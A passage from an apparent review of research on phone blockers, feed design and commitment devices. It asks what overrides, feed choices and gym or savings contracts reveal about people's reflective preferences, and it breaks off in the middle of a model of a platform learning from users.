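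If people turn a blocker off without really meaning to give it up, some of them should turn it back on when someone suggests it. Peña-Albert, Ingram and colleagues tested this in *Restoring Engagement in Digital Self-Control Tools Using Nudge Reconfiguration Prompts* (2026) with Detox, an iPhone app that briefly blocks other apps after a set number of minutes of continuous use. Of its 472 daily users, 252 had turned this feature off or set the minutes so high that it never took effect. The researchers randomly chose 138 of them to see a single prompt suggesting a one-minute block after every ten minutes of use. The other 114 saw no prompt.

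Of those who saw the prompt, 63 (46%) accepted. The feature blocked an app for about 30% of them on an average day in the week before, and for 58.5% in the week after. Among people who saw no prompt, the figure fell from 38.8% to 31.3% over the same period. The initial 30% among those who accepted seems inconsistent with the claim that they had disabled the feature, but perhaps many had done so only recently.

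Peña-Albert and colleagues estimate an effect of 36 percentage points on accepters, but people chose whether to accept, so that comparison isn't random. The random comparison, between everyone who saw the prompt and those who didn't, gives an effect of about 16 points. After about a month, the accepters were at the same level as those who had seen no prompt.

People who accepted were already using stricter settings than those who refused, with time limits about a fifth shorter on average. They were also less likely to pick "Chill" as their goal for the day (15.6% of the time, against 26.2% for those who refused). The two groups did not differ detectably in the screen-time goals they stated when they installed Detox, or in how often they said they regretted scrolling.

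Peña-Albert and colleagues conclude that behaviour in the app is a better guide than what people report about themselves. This is plausible, but the evidence is thin. With only 63 accepters and 75 refusers, the study could easily have missed a modest difference in regret. The surveys also dated from installation, while the settings were current. The researchers count a daily goal as behaviour, but it is also a kind of statement. The recency and specificity of the evidence seem to matter, perhaps as much as whether it consists of words or actions.

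Other studies of dismissible limits give mixed results. *Effects of an intervention targeting social media app use on well-being outcomes* reports a randomised trial of Wellspent, an app that shows a full-screen reminder when users reach a limit they set. Wellspent users spent less time on their most problematic apps than a control group did, but did not become more confident in their self-control. *Active nudging towards digital well-being* (2025) studied easily dismissed prompts built into the iPhone. Participants began to return to their old pattern of use after a few days.

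### Three readings of an override

A person who tries to close the feed at ten and taps past the blocker at eleven may have lapsed. They may also have changed their mind, if the exam that made them set the limit is over. Or the limit may have been badly set, so that it blocks something they never meant to give up. The log contains the same tap in each case, but other data could help distinguish them.

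Researchers could ask users whether they regret overriding a block, but the timing of the question matters. Suppose an evening of scrolling gave someone 6 units of pleasure and the resulting tiredness took away 5 the next day. The evening was worth having by the long-run standard. But the next morning, the pleasure is over and the person is tired, so they may regret an evening they would choose again on reflection. Present bias distorts their judgement in the morning as it did at night, but in the opposite direction. It would be fairer to ask a few days later, when both the pleasure and the tiredness are in the past. The question should also be about one particular override. The regret question in the Detox study was about scrolling in general, which may be partly why it failed to predict anything.

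What people do with the limit afterwards also helps distinguish why they dismissed it. People who lapsed have reason to restore the same limit or set a stricter one, whereas people who changed their minds have reason to leave it off. If the limit was badly set, they should bring it back in a different form, perhaps at another hour or for another app. With HabitLab, this test can fail because someone who lapses at every visit and always means to restart tomorrow leaves the same record as someone who has changed their mind.

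Kovacs and colleagues suggest asking people in advance which level they will want in future, rather than which they want for the current visit. This would better separate people who keep lapsing from people who have revised their goal. Those who keep lapsing should accept a fixed setting for next week, because the annoyance is not immediate, while those who have revised their goal should refuse. The Detox prompt came close to this, but its users could change the setting back at any time. The 46% who accepted probably include some who had lapsed, some who had forgotten about the feature, and some who agree to most suggestions.

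The time and context of an override give weaker evidence, at least in the Danish data. If tiredness and temptation explained most failures to turn back, teenagers should have turned back least often late at night. On weekdays they did, turning back from 21.5% of attempts after midnight compared with 24.3% in the early morning. At weekends the pattern reversed, and they turned back most often after midnight. During the autumn school break they turned back from 19.9% of attempts, compared with 23.1% on ordinary weekdays. This could reflect a considered change of mind, since an hour on TikTok interferes with less when there is no school, but boredom and a lack of supervision could produce the same difference. These teenagers had also joined a study that rewarded them with a gift card, so they were mostly dismissing the researchers' pause, not a limit of their own.

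A longer delay would be a more direct test. Six seconds is enough to catch a habitual tap, but a craving can easily last longer. If an override took effect only after twenty minutes, many lapses should disappear, while someone with a considered reason would still want to go ahead. The different snooze delays in Phone Dashboard allow this kind of comparison. But a wait can also deter someone with a good but urgent reason, such as a friend who needs an answer.

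Badly set limits may be common, judging by the Danish planning group. These teenagers had to set a time limit at every visit, using a slider that started at one minute and went up to 45. On average they used only 27% of the time they had allowed themselves, so most of the limits were too loose to restrain them. They reached their limit 7,675 times, and in 56.5% of those cases they did a small task, such as tracing a pattern on the screen, and carried on. Some of these were surely lapses, but others may have happened because a teenager in a hurry had left the slider at one minute. People can even treat a loose limit as an allowance, which might explain why, in early experiments, people with optional limits spent more time online than people with none.

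A block can also cover more than the user wants to limit. *Blocking mobile internet on smartphones improves sustained attention* (Castelo, Kushlev and colleagues, 2025) tested a block on the phone's whole internet connection and found benefits for attention, mental health and subjective well-being. But a block that broad also cuts off online maps and messages, so a person who lifts it may still hold their original aim. The same problem can occur within a single app. A one sec user found it hard to limit Instagram because friends' messages arrive in the same app as the feed. When that user taps through the pause to answer a friend, the override shows that they want the messages, but not whether they also want the feed.

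## SwitchTube and the Twitter audit: wanting a different feed

A time limit doesn't address the complaint of someone who wants their friends' messages on Instagram but not the feed. Such complaints are common. Lukoff and colleagues asked 606 American YouTube users what, if anything, they wanted to change about their use, and more answers were about the kind of videos they watched than about the time they spent.

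### What YouTube users wanted to change

The survey was the first stage of the 2023 SwitchTube study. The researchers described it to participants as a survey of watching habits, so it should not have attracted mainly people who wanted to cut down. Even so, 40% were already trying to take more control of how they spent their time on YouTube, and another 8% planned to start within a month. Most of the others felt in control, but many also wanted to change something. Of the whole sample, 71% named at least one goal.

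They named 817 goals in total. Of these, 37% were to spend less time on YouTube and 5% were to spend more. About half (51%) concerned content, with 28% being to see more of some kind of video and 23% to see less. People most often wanted more educational or useful videos and fewer "meaningless" ones. Some of the content goals were complaints about advertising, which have little to do with self-control. Without them, content still accounts for about 46% of the goals.

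The wish to sound respectable probably doesn't explain most of these stated preferences, although "educational" is a respectable answer. If it did, people should have asked for less entertainment, but roughly 27 goals were for more videos that were entertaining, funny or interesting, and only about 13 were for fewer.

Lukoff and colleagues calculate that the screen-time tools built into phones address only about 40% of the goals, mainly those about time. Someone who wants better videos may well set a timer if that is the only tool available.

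### Three versions of YouTube

The researchers then built SwitchTube, an Android app that plays YouTube videos, and 46 people from the survey used it for three weeks. All were trying or planning to change their YouTube use. They were also heavy users, with a median self-estimate of 87 minutes a day in YouTube's own mobile app.

Participants spent a week with each of three versions. Explore opened on an endless page of recommendations and automatically played another video when one ended. Focus opened on a search bar, with no autoplay, no related videos, and no recommendations unless the user turned on a category such as music. Switch let participants toggle between the two. After a session, participants rated from 1 to 7 how in control they had felt, how satisfied they were, and how well the session had supported their personal goals. The table gives medians.

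| | Explore | Focus | Switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Felt in control | 4.1 | 5.0 | 5.4 |
| Satisfaction | 4.2 | 4.8 | 5.3 |
| Supported personal goals | 4.3 | 4.8 | 5.3 |
| Minutes in the app that week | 117 | 145 | 107 |
| Videos started that week | 16.5 | 11 | 11 |

Participants rated both Focus and Switch above Explore on all three questions. Switch was clearly ahead of Focus only on satisfaction. Its lead on the other two questions could be due to chance.

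People spent more time in Focus than in Explore, though the researchers had expected them to spend less. They started fewer videos in Focus but stayed with each one longer, for a median of 10.6 minutes compared with 6.6. One participant noticed that they had spent more time in Focus but felt better about what they had watched. The revealed preference itself depends on which behaviour the observer counts. A company would conclude that these people preferred Explore if it counted videos started, but Focus if it counted minutes.

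In the Switch week, participants used the toggle a median of 8.5 times. Some of this switching was out of curiosity about how the modes differed. People also chose a mode to suit their purpose, such as Focus to learn how to fix a flat tyre and Explore for entertainment. One participant, whose family collects editions of Monopoly, looked for videos of new ones late at night and found scrolling easier than searching. The researchers had not foreseen another common pattern, in which people searched for a video in Focus and then turned on Explore to see related ones, as they wanted recommendations only after choosing the first video themselves.

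Under the β–δ model, it is odd that a toggle people could switch freely helped, because a person who finds the recommendations tempting at night would simply turn them on. Lukoff and colleagues think Switch worked because people in Focus did not see the tempting videos. This fits the evidence from one sec that many taps are habitual responses to a cue. One SwitchTube participant discovered that autoplay had kept them watching far more than they had realised. Turning on Explore is not necessarily a lapse either, since someone who has finished a tutorial and wants to see what else there is may be doing what they intended.

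However, Explore was a poor stand-in for YouTube. The researchers could not access people's personal recommendations, so they showed the most popular videos in the United States. They also made Explore distracting on purpose by adding the word "viral" to every search. They expect that personalised recommendations would have raised satisfaction with Explore but made it fit people's goals less well. Switch always came last, when participants already knew both modes, which may have helped its ratings. Participants could also keep using YouTube itself, and the researchers did not measure whether their total viewing changed.

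### Hiding or emptying the feed

On a computer, people can already get something like Focus by installing a browser extension. *Self-Control in Cyberspace* (Lyngs, Lukoff and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 367 self-control tools available in August 2018 and found 67 that removed parts of particular websites, most often Facebook (26 tools) and YouTube (17). People who install these tools have chosen to remove something they don't want while keeping the rest of the site.

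*'I Just Want to Hack Myself to Not Get Distracted'* (Lyngs, Lukoff and colleagues, 2020) describes an experiment with 58 Oxford students who all felt that Facebook often distracted them. For two weeks, one group had no news feed on their laptops. A second group had to type in why they had come to Facebook and then saw reminders of what they had typed. A control group only got a white background.

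Without the feed, students scrolled 73% less and their average visit fell from 72 seconds to 56. Their total time on Facebook did not fall significantly, but only 14 people in this group had usable logs, so the researchers could easily have missed a moderate drop. Some students said they used Facebook as much as before but spent the time messaging. The reminders had more effect on time, cutting the median from 27 minutes a day to 15, but hiding the feed did more to change what students used Facebook for. Students often found the reminders annoying, especially when they only wanted to send a message.

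Some students without a feed on their laptops worried about missing things. They still had it on their phones, and a few liked this arrangement. One said they could enjoy the feed's benefits without "being sucked into it on two platforms". An observer who saw this student hide the feed on a laptop and open it on a phone could easily mistake the phone use for a lapse.

*Starving the Newsfeed for Social Media Detox* (Purohit, Bergram and colleagues, 2023) tested a browser extension that emptied the Facebook feed on every device at once. The extension unfollowed a user's friends, pages and groups, which removes their posts from the feed without ending the friendships. The study randomly assigned people to a strict version, a self-regulated version or no change. The strict version unfollowed again anyone the user tried to refollow, while the self-regulated version let users refollow whoever they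 liked. Of the 327 people who enrolled, 138 provided usable data from both browser and phone.

Time on Facebook fell by 64% with the strict version and 39% with the self-regulated one. The second figure is imprecise, with a confidence interval from about 7% to 62%. The groups differed more clearly in how they felt about the experience, with 56% of the strict group making negative comments, compared with 21% of the self-regulated group and 23% of those whose feed had not changed.

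In Purohit and colleagues' partial records, both groups ended up following over 60% fewer accounts than before, so the self-regulated group does not appear to have restored its old feeds. People in that group may have been happier because they brought back the few people they missed, or just because they knew they could. A SwitchTube participant likewise valued having the toggle even when they didn't use it.

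Neither the original feeds nor the nearly empty ones reliably show what people would choose. People refollowed few accounts, which might mean they did not want most of what had been in their feeds, but refollowing takes effort, and two weeks is a short time in which to notice who is missing. The original feeds partly reflected inertia, because Facebook makes people follow each new friend by default.

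### Ranking tweets by what people say they want

Removing a feed is a crude way to improve it. More than half of the Oxford students said the news feed did not give them what they wanted, and they asked for ways to filter or limit it. Their ideas included a slider to control how much they saw of different people and a limit of ten posts an hour. A platform could do the equivalent by ranking posts according to what users say they want to see.

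In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) examined how such a feed would differ from the one Twitter (now X) was showing people in February 2023. Twitter ranked tweets by predicting whether a user would engage with them, for example by replying, retweeting or lingering. The researchers recruited 806 American users and collected, for each, the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown them and the ten most recent tweets from accounts they followed.

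The chronological set makes it possible to separate the algorithm's effect from people's choices about whom to follow. If someone follows angry accounts, both sets will contain angry tweets, so any extra anger in the algorithm's set comes from the ranking. But the algorithm might still be giving people what they want if they prefer the angrier tweets from the accounts they follow. The researchers therefore mixed the two sets and asked users about every tweet, including whether they wanted to be shown tweets like it.

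They then built a third feed from the answers. Each tweet scored 1 for yes, 0 for indifferent and −1 for no, and the ten highest-scoring tweets formed the user's stated-preference feed.

The tweets that Twitter's algorithm picked sounded angrier than those in the chronological feed (by 0.47 standard deviations) and were more partisan and more hostile to the other political side (by 0.24 each). Among political tweets alone, the difference in anger was 0.75. Readers felt worse about the other side after reading the algorithm's selection, although they also felt slightly happier.

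Overall, users wanted the algorithm's tweets slightly more than the chronological ones (by 0.06 standard deviations), but they wanted its political tweets less (by 0.18). Twitter's experiments had shown that people spent more time on the site with the engagement-based feed. So engagement and stated preference agreed for much of what people saw, and conflicted most clearly over politics. A user who blocked Twitter because of the political arguments might have liked the rest of the feed.

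The stated-preference feed contained less anger, sadness and anxiety than Twitter's, and more happiness. It was also less partisan and less hostile, almost entirely because it had fewer tweets from the reader's political opponents and fewer attacking the reader's own side. Tweets attacking the other side were about as common as in Twitter's feed. Milli and colleagues found no significant difference between the feeds in how readers felt about each side afterwards.

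People may prefer a one-sided feed even after calm consideration. Milli and colleagues suggest that political loyalty may be partly a deliberate preference rather than a reflex. In that case, a feed could match people's reflective preferences and still be bad for political debate. Alternatively, the ratings may not have been very reflective. Someone answering survey questions about their twentieth tweet may react to it almost as quickly as they would in the feed.

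The third feed also had few tweets to choose from, about 20 per person, and Twitter had selected around half of those for engagement. People might have welcomed civil tweets from political opponents if there had been more of them. The researchers tried a variant that ranked less hostile tweets higher when scores tied, which was common because there were only three possible scores. This greatly reduced hostile content without showing people more from their own side. But no one used either version of the feed, so it isn't known whether people would have liked it after a week or kept opening it.

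A more recent audit suggests that the kind of engagement matters. *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) compared the feeds of 715 American users in autumn 2024 with the values those users said they held, such as tradition or caring for others. Posts from the accounts they followed tended to express those values (an average correlation of 0.30), but the posts that X's algorithm promoted from among these had a slight negative correlation with them (−0.15).

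People's likes and reposts matched their stated values fairly well, but their replies did not. Among Democrats, replies even conflicted slightly with those values. For Republicans the mismatch was small, and in a repeat of the study their replies slightly matched their values. Code that Twitter published in 2023 gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. Epstein and colleagues suggest that users argue with posts they dislike and the algorithm responds by showing them more of those posts. They haven't tested this directly, and their evidence on individual engagement comes from only 149 people.

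Whom people follow would be a much better guide to their stated values than their replies. The divide here isn't simply between what people do and what they say, because following an account, liking a post and replying to it are all behaviour.

### Telling a feed what one wants

TikTok users have less say from the start because the main feed doesn't require them to choose accounts to follow. The algorithm infers their interests from signals such as how long they watch each video. Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, tested how well users can correct it. Marking a video "Not Interested" was the most effective control, but the option is hard to find in the app. When accounts stopped marking videos from an unwanted topic, that topic often dominated their feeds again.

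A user who marks videos this way probably expects the effect to last, as they would expect a blocker to stay on. If they have to keep repeating the request, they may give up without changing their mind. One of the Oxford students said they kept marking Facebook posts as uninteresting, but new ones kept replacing them. Low use of such controls is therefore weak evidence that people like what they see.

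The social network Bluesky gives users more choice by letting them pick from custom feeds that other people have built, each with its own ranking algorithm. *Paper Skygest* (2026) describes one that recommends academic papers. Researchers have also built systems on Bluesky that let people design their own feeds. *Bonsai* (2025) reports that participants could often describe a feed they wanted in ordinary language, but some struggled to put their interests into words and would rather have given examples of posts. Others felt in control of their existing engagement-based feeds.

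Participants in *PILOT* (2025), a study of another such system, used quick reactions while browsing and written rules when they wanted to be more deliberate. They also needed to see what the system had recorded about them so they could correct it. A single survey answer or written instruction is therefore a rough first statement of a reflective preference. *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026) suggests that describing a feed in advance could make people's use more purposeful, and that they might one day keep separate feeds for information, friends and entertainment. Whether this would improve their attention or mental health over time is not yet known.

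### What a whole-app blocker hides

An observer can learn much less about what a user wants from a phone blocker than from any of these systems. In the 2019 review, 121 of the 223 Chrome extensions reduced distractions without blocking access, for example by hiding a feed, compared with only 18 of the 144 phone apps. The reason seems to be technical. A browser extension can change the page a user sees, but a phone app has little control over how another app looks and can do little except block or restrict it. Lyngs and colleagues expected developers to offer finer controls on phones if Apple and Google allowed it. Someone who blocked all of Facebook on a phone in 2018 may have had no way to block only part of it.

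Whether someone blocks an app can hide which parts of it they want. Suppose that, by one person's own long-run standard, an evening of messages on an app is worth 3 and an evening of its feed is worth −2. The whole app is worth 1, so they don't block it. For a second person, the feed is also worth −2, but the messages are worth only 1. The app leaves this person 1 worse off, so they block it and lose their messages too. Both want the messages without the feed, yet an observer sees one person who seems content with the app and another who has rejected it. Both would hide only the feed if they could.

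The same problem affects estimates of overuse in minutes. Phone Dashboard could limit an app but not a feature within it, so the estimate of 48 excess minutes a day doesn't show what people wanted to do less of. The excess could be spread evenly across everything people did on the apps, or it could come almost entirely from autoplay or political arguments.

Using a tool that hides the feed shows that the feed was the problem and the messages weren't, but not whether the person wanted no feed or a better one. Observing several tools together would help, since people often combine them. In *I finally felt I had the tools to control these urges*, Lyngs, Lukoff and colleagues (2024) ran workshops in which 280 students thought about their goals and then chose from a range of self-control tools. About half answered a follow-up one to three months later. The typical respondent was still using two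 kinds of tool, usually across a phone and a laptop, and most had tried a combination that no one else had. A single blocker's log would have shown only part of what such a student was trying to change.

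## Gym contracts: commitments that do not show a self-control problem

Most of the phone research is based on the assumption that people who accept a limit on themselves want to change their behavior and doubt they can do it unaided. Carrera, Royer and colleagues (2019), in *Who chooses commitment?*, tested this assumption on 1,248 members of a gym in the American Midwest. Many members accepted both contracts to go to the gym more and contracts to go less, which counts against the assumption.

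### Contracts in both directions

Members answered an online questionnaire, and the researchers then tracked their visits for four weeks. One question offered a choice between $80 for certain and $80 only if the member went to the gym on at least 12 days in those weeks. The second option never pays more than the first, so the usual explanation for choosing it is that people want to pressure themselves to exercise. Another offered a choice between $80 for certain and $80 only if the member went on 11 days or fewer. Some members also saw versions with thresholds of 8 and 16 days. At most one of a member's answers took effect, so nobody could end up with both contracts.

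| Threshold | Accepted the contract to go more | Accepted the contract to go less | Of those who accepted "more", also accepted "less" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 days | 64% | 34% | 47% |
| 12 days | 49% | 31% | 43% |
| 16 days | 32% | 27% | 43% |

At the 12-day threshold, about a fifth of all members accepted both contracts. These choices cannot come from one stable wish. The first contract suits someone who wants to go at least 12 times and fears falling short, while the second suits someone who wants to stay below 12 and fears going too often. No number of visits meets both conditions, so a sensible wish for both a minimum and a maximum doesn't explain the choices. Indifference doesn't either, because a member who is sure to go 15 times loses nothing by accepting the first contract but would give up either $80 or at least four visits under the second.

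Carrera and colleagues checked whether inattention or confusion could explain these choices. Only 3.5% of members failed a question designed to catch people who weren't reading, and excluding everyone who failed any attention check lowered acceptance of the "less" contracts only from 31% to 30%. Members did not seem to mix up the two contracts, because those who expected frequent visits rated their chances of success higher under the "more" contract and lower under the "less" contract. Members were also unusually numerate, with 95% answering two arithmetic questions correctly.

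The remaining explanation is that people value such offers imprecisely. Random errors don't cancel out in a yes-or-no choice that few people have good reason to accept. Carrera and colleagues give an example in which 5% of people want a contract and 10% of all choices are mistakes. Out of 1,000 people, 50 want the contract and 45 of them accept it. Of the other 950, 95 accept it by mistake. Take-up is 14%, nearly three times the real demand, and about two thirds of those who accept don't want the contract.

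Some people may also like saying yes, feel pressure to do so, or assume that a researcher would not offer them something worthless. Error and agreeableness would both explain why members who accepted one contract were more likely to accept its opposite. Among those who took the 12-day "less" contract, 67% also took the "more" contract, compared with 49% of members overall. If most members had chosen contracts to control their own behavior, those who wanted to go more should have been the least likely to accept a contract to go less.

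### What people would pay for a push

These members did have a self-control problem and partly knew it, but the contracts were a poor way to identify who had it. The members predicted that they would make 11.5 visits in the four weeks without any incentive, but they made 7.2. Carrera and colleagues estimate their average β at 0.55, and the β they believed they had at 0.84.

Carrera and colleagues propose a different test, which compares how much people value an incentive with how much they expect to earn from it. Someone with no self-control problem should value a payment of $1 a visit at about $1 for each visit they expect to make. Members expected to make 12.9 visits at that rate, but on average they valued the payment at $18.30. The extra $5.38 suggests that they also wanted the push to exercise. Carrera and colleagues call this kind of excess the *behaviour change premium*.

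Part of the $5.38 may only reflect that people like being offered an incentive. The researchers therefore prefer to leave out the first dollar and measure what members would give up for a higher rate, say $3 a visit instead of $2. The premium averaged $1.20 for each added dollar. Members expected each added dollar to produce 0.67 more visits, so they valued getting themselves to the gym one more time at about $1.80.

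Errors distort this measure less because people can name too low a price as easily as too high a one. About a third of the individual estimates were negative, which, taken literally, would mean those members wanted to exercise less. Any one person's figure may be badly wrong, but the average is still informative.

The premium barely predicted who accepted a contract. A member whose premium was one standard deviation above average was only about 3 percentage points more likely to accept a contract to go more. Members who accepted the 12-day contract had an estimated β of 0.50, close to the 0.55 for everyone. Members who most overestimated their future attendance were more likely to accept. Excluding people who had accepted both contracts did not make the premium a better predictor.

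To make members more aware of the problem, the researchers also showed a random group a graph of their own past visits and told them that earlier participants had overestimated their attendance by about one visit a week. These members put a premium on behaviour change that was $1.36 higher per dollar of incentive, but their acceptance of contracts to go more fell by 8 percentage points from a base of 52%. If accepting a commitment were a sign of self-knowledge, acceptance should have risen.

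Demand for the contract can reasonably fall when the future is uncertain. Someone who gives themselves a 90% chance of reaching 12 visits expects to lose $8 on average. If they lower that estimate to 60% after seeing the graph, the expected loss rises to $32. They now know that they need help, but also that they are more likely than they thought to lose money on this contract without getting that help.

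By the long-run standard, the contracts left the people who accepted them worse off by an average of $7.91, $18.69 and $10.51 at the three thresholds. For the 12-day contract, the researchers' figures imply that the average member lost about $21 in forfeited payments and gained only about $2.50 from the extra exercise. The gain was small partly because members put off going and then crammed in visits near the end, some at inconvenient times. A subsidy of $1.90 a visit for everyone would have raised average attendance by as much and produced over three times the net benefit to society.

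These losses don't carry over to blockers, which seldom cost anyone $80, but the result about take-up may well, because installing a free blocker can be as casual as ticking a box in a questionnaire. Carrera and colleagues suggest that the same problem affects other experiments. In one by Augenblick and colleagues, about 60% of subjects chose to commit themselves, but only 33% showed present bias in how they scheduled their work.

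People may also commit themselves without expecting to fail. In the laboratory tasks in *Conquering the inner couch potato*, participants could rule out an easier or quicker option in advance to get a larger reward. Their choices suggested a wish to increase their motivation more than a fear that their willpower would fail. Similarly, someone may start a focus timer because it helps them begin work, even if they had no great urge to open a feed.

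### Penalties people chose and then paid

The gym members were risking money that the researchers had offered them. *When Commitment Fails* (John, 2018) reports a field experiment in the Philippines in which people risked their own savings. A bank offered them an account with fixed weekly or fortnightly deposits towards a goal such as school fees. Clients chose their own penalty for falling three deposits behind, subject to a minimum, and the penalty went to charity.

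Marketers visited people at home, and 159 signed up for an account. When the opening deposit was due a week later, 45 didn't pay it, which suggests some had agreed mainly to please the visitor. The other 114, or 27% of those who received the offer, opened an account. Of these, 55% defaulted and lost between 150 and 300 pesos, about a day's wage.

Emergencies such as illness or a lost job explain few of the defaults. Of the 63 clients who defaulted, 35 never made another deposit after the first, whereas defaults caused by emergencies should have been spread over the months of saving. Emergencies occurred at a rate of about 2.8% a week in the local population, which is too low to explain so many defaults right after the first deposit.

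John thinks many clients underestimated their present bias and chose penalties too small to work, much as a partly naive person picks a blocker that is too easy to dismiss. In the experiment, 80% of clients chose the lowest penalty the bank allowed. Among people who showed present bias, those who reported feeling more tempted were less likely to sign up. Those of them who did sign up tended to choose higher penalties, though the evidence on penalties comes from only 109 clients.

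The account still raised average savings. People offered it saved 429 pesos more with the bank than a control group, which saved 27. But much of that gain came from the clients who completed their plans, while most of those who opened an account paid a penalty.

On John's account, the clients who defaulted still wanted to save but misjudged what it would take. A person who installs the mildest available blocker and dismisses it on the first night may be in the same position. If so, the override doesn't mean they have changed their mind about what they want, but the blocker they chose doesn't help them get it.

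### Why people who want less may have no blocker

People may go without a blocker because they are content with how they use their phone, but there are other explanations. The most familiar is naivety, and *Paying Not to Go to the Gym*, by DellaVigna and Malmendier, suggests how long it can last. They followed 7,752 members of three American health clubs over three years. Members who paid a flat fee of over $70 a month went 4.3 times a month on average, so each visit cost them more than $17, although they could have bought a ten-visit pass at $10 a visit. They passed up about $600 each in savings over their membership.

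People who know their weaknesses may also decide against a commitment. Laibson (2015), in *Why don't present-biased agents make commitments?*, imagines someone with an hour-long task. The cost of doing it varies from day to day between $0 and $40, depending on what else is going on, and each day of delay costs $5. The person has a β of 0.7 and knows it. If they commit in advance to doing the task on the first day, it will cost $20 on average. If they stay free, they will put it off longer than they should, but will probably do it on a fairly convenient day. Staying free costs them about $16 on average, including the delays, so they are right not to commit.

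Commitment is more attractive when the task is about equally hard every day, because there is less to gain from waiting, and less attractive when it takes money or trouble to arrange. With a β of 0.7, a set-up cost of $5 eliminates most of the cases in which a fully sophisticated person in Laibson's model would commit. Partial naivety eliminates more, because people who underestimate how long they will procrastinate also underestimate how much a deadline would help them. Laibson concludes that demand for commitment is "a special case rather than the general case", although devices that cost little or nothing may still attract users.

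Blockers are among the cheapest commitments, and Laibson's 2018 lecture lists them as a common example. The lecture also describes a laboratory experiment in which 36.4% of subjects used a commitment device to avoid surfing the web during a work task. But even a free blocker reduces flexibility. A person who sometimes needs YouTube to repair a boiler, or Instagram to find out where friends are meeting, may sensibly accept some wasted evenings rather than use one.

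Others may already have limits that wouldn't appear in a phone log. Laibson points out that schools and employers impose many constraints that help people with self-control problems, such as laptop bans and intermediate deadlines, even though students mostly don't ask for them. A partner who insists on turning off email at ten can also serve the same purpose as a blocker.

### Leaving alone and leaving together

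A person can also wish that a platform didn't exist and still have good reason to use it. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025) measured how much American college students valued TikTok and Instagram. Using the standard method, which takes everyone else's use as given, they estimated that the platforms made students better off. The estimate became negative when they included the harm that a popular platform does to people who aren't on it.

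The 2023 version of *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* shows how both results can hold. On average, users wanted $59 to leave TikTok while others in their network stayed, but they would have paid $28 for everyone, including themselves, to leave. For Instagram, the figures were $47 and $10. By this estimate, 64% of active TikTok users and 48% of active Instagram users were worse off than if the platform had not existed. A policy brief on the work, *Product market traps in social media* (2026), calls this a product market trap, in which many people feel pressured to use a product because others do, though they would prefer it not to exist.

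These answers are consistent because they concern different choices. Compared with the present situation, the average TikTok user values everyone leaving at +$28 and leaving alone at −$59. A blocker can only help a user leave alone. It would remove the videos and messages, but other people would keep talking about them, so the more effective the blocker, the worse off the user would be.

At both noon and night, the student would most like nobody to be on TikTok, but would rather be on it than be the only one who isn't. This preference doesn't change over the day, so it isn't a case of present bias. The problem is what everyone else will do, which the student's own commitment device can't change. An agreement among friends or a campus-wide rule might help, but neither would appear in anyone's phone settings.

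The trap also affects how much value we can infer from continued use. The $59 that someone wants for leaving TikTok while others stay reflects both their enjoyment of the app and their dislike of being left out, so counting all of it as enjoyment overstates the platform's benefit. The evidence comes from college students, whose friends are probably on the same few apps, and the effect may be weaker for people with more scattered social lives.

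### Choices that people repeat

The gym experiment is a serious problem for anyone who counts installations as evidence of a self-control problem, but less of one for the best phone studies. The gym members accepted or refused the contracts in a single sitting, without having lived under them. Carrera and colleagues themselves cite a study of data-entry workers by Kaur, Kremer and Mullainathan, in which taking up a commitment was related to signs of present bias only after workers had used the contracts repeatedly. These workers met their targets 97.4% of the time, according to John's review of earlier experiments.

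The Phone Dashboard participants had this kind of experience, since most kept binding limits for weeks and on average passed up money to keep them. Inertia may explain some of this, but a limit that keeps closing Instagram is harder to ignore than a contract signed once and forgotten.

The lasting fall in phone use shows that the limits worked, but it is weaker evidence about what people wanted. When Carrera and colleagues gave the 12-day contract to a random group of gym members, it added 3.5 visits for those who had wanted it and 4.0 for those who had turned it down. A commitment can therefore change behaviour just as much in people who did not want it. The evidence that people wanted the phone limits has to come from their keeping and paying for them.

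Prices can mislead too. Carrera and colleagues warn that if people can name only prices of zero or more, errors will push the average up, because those who dislike a device cannot show it. This objection applies less to the bonus in the phone study, because participants valued it at more than they could expect to earn from it, which is close to the test Carrera and colleagues recommend. The wish to use these apps less therefore looks real on average, though it remains in doubt for any one person.

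An earlier experiment at a company gym also suggests that commitments can help. Royer, Stehr and Sydnor, who also worked on the later gym study, found that paying workers to exercise had modest long-run effects at best. But workers who could also sign a commitment contract were still exercising more a year after the payments ended. Only 12% signed, and they staked money they had earned. Across the experiments that Carrera and colleagues reviewed, an average of 22% of people accepted contracts with penalties when they risked their own money, compared with 47% when the researchers provided the money.

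John's clients also had a second chance to choose, when the bank let them order the account again. Reordering required a new savings plan and a good deal of paperwork, but no money. Two thirds of those who had completed their plans reordered. Since about 46% of all clients reordered, roughly a quarter of those who had defaulted must have done so too. These defaulters had already lost about a day's wage to the first contract, so their second request is much better evidence that they wanted help with saving than their first signature was.

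## A platform that learns from a user with conflicting preferences

Researchers can pay people, interview them and wait to see whether they choose a commitment a second time, but a platform that recommends videos mostly has to rely on its records of what people watched. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, ask how well such a platform would do if its only goal were to make its users happy.

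Kleinberg and colleagues deliberately leave profit out of their model. Even a well-meaning platform can make people worse off if it assumes that they want whatever holds their attention. The researchers compare such a platform to a party host who notices an empty bowl of potato chips and refills it, although the guest who ate them was hoping the bowl would go away. If the bowl had held salad, the host would have been right to refill it.

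### How a session works in the model

The model splits the user into two decision-makers. System 1 is impulsive and reacts only to the item on the screen. System 2 looks ahead, and Kleinberg and colleagues treat its preferences as the user's actual ones, so they correspond to reflective preferences. System 2 decides whether to open the platform. If an item appeals to system 1, the user goes straight on to the next one. Otherwise, system 2 decides whether to stay.

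Four numbers describe the content and the user's alternatives:

- The *value*, v̄, is the average benefit that system 2 gets from an item while it is still interested.
- The *outside option*, W, is the benefit the user would get by spending the same time elsewhere.
- The *span*, q, is the probability after each item that system 2 still wants more. Once it has had enough, further items bring it no benefit.
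- The *moreishness*, p, is the probability that an item appeals to system 1 and so carries the user on to the next.

A session has two phases. In the first, system 2 is still interested. This phase lasts 1/(1 − q) items on average, and each item brings a net benefit of v̄ − W. In the second phase, system 2 wants to leave but has to wait for an item that doesn't appeal to system 1. That takes p/(1 − p) further items on average, and each costs the user W in lost time. Adding the two phases gives

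average session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

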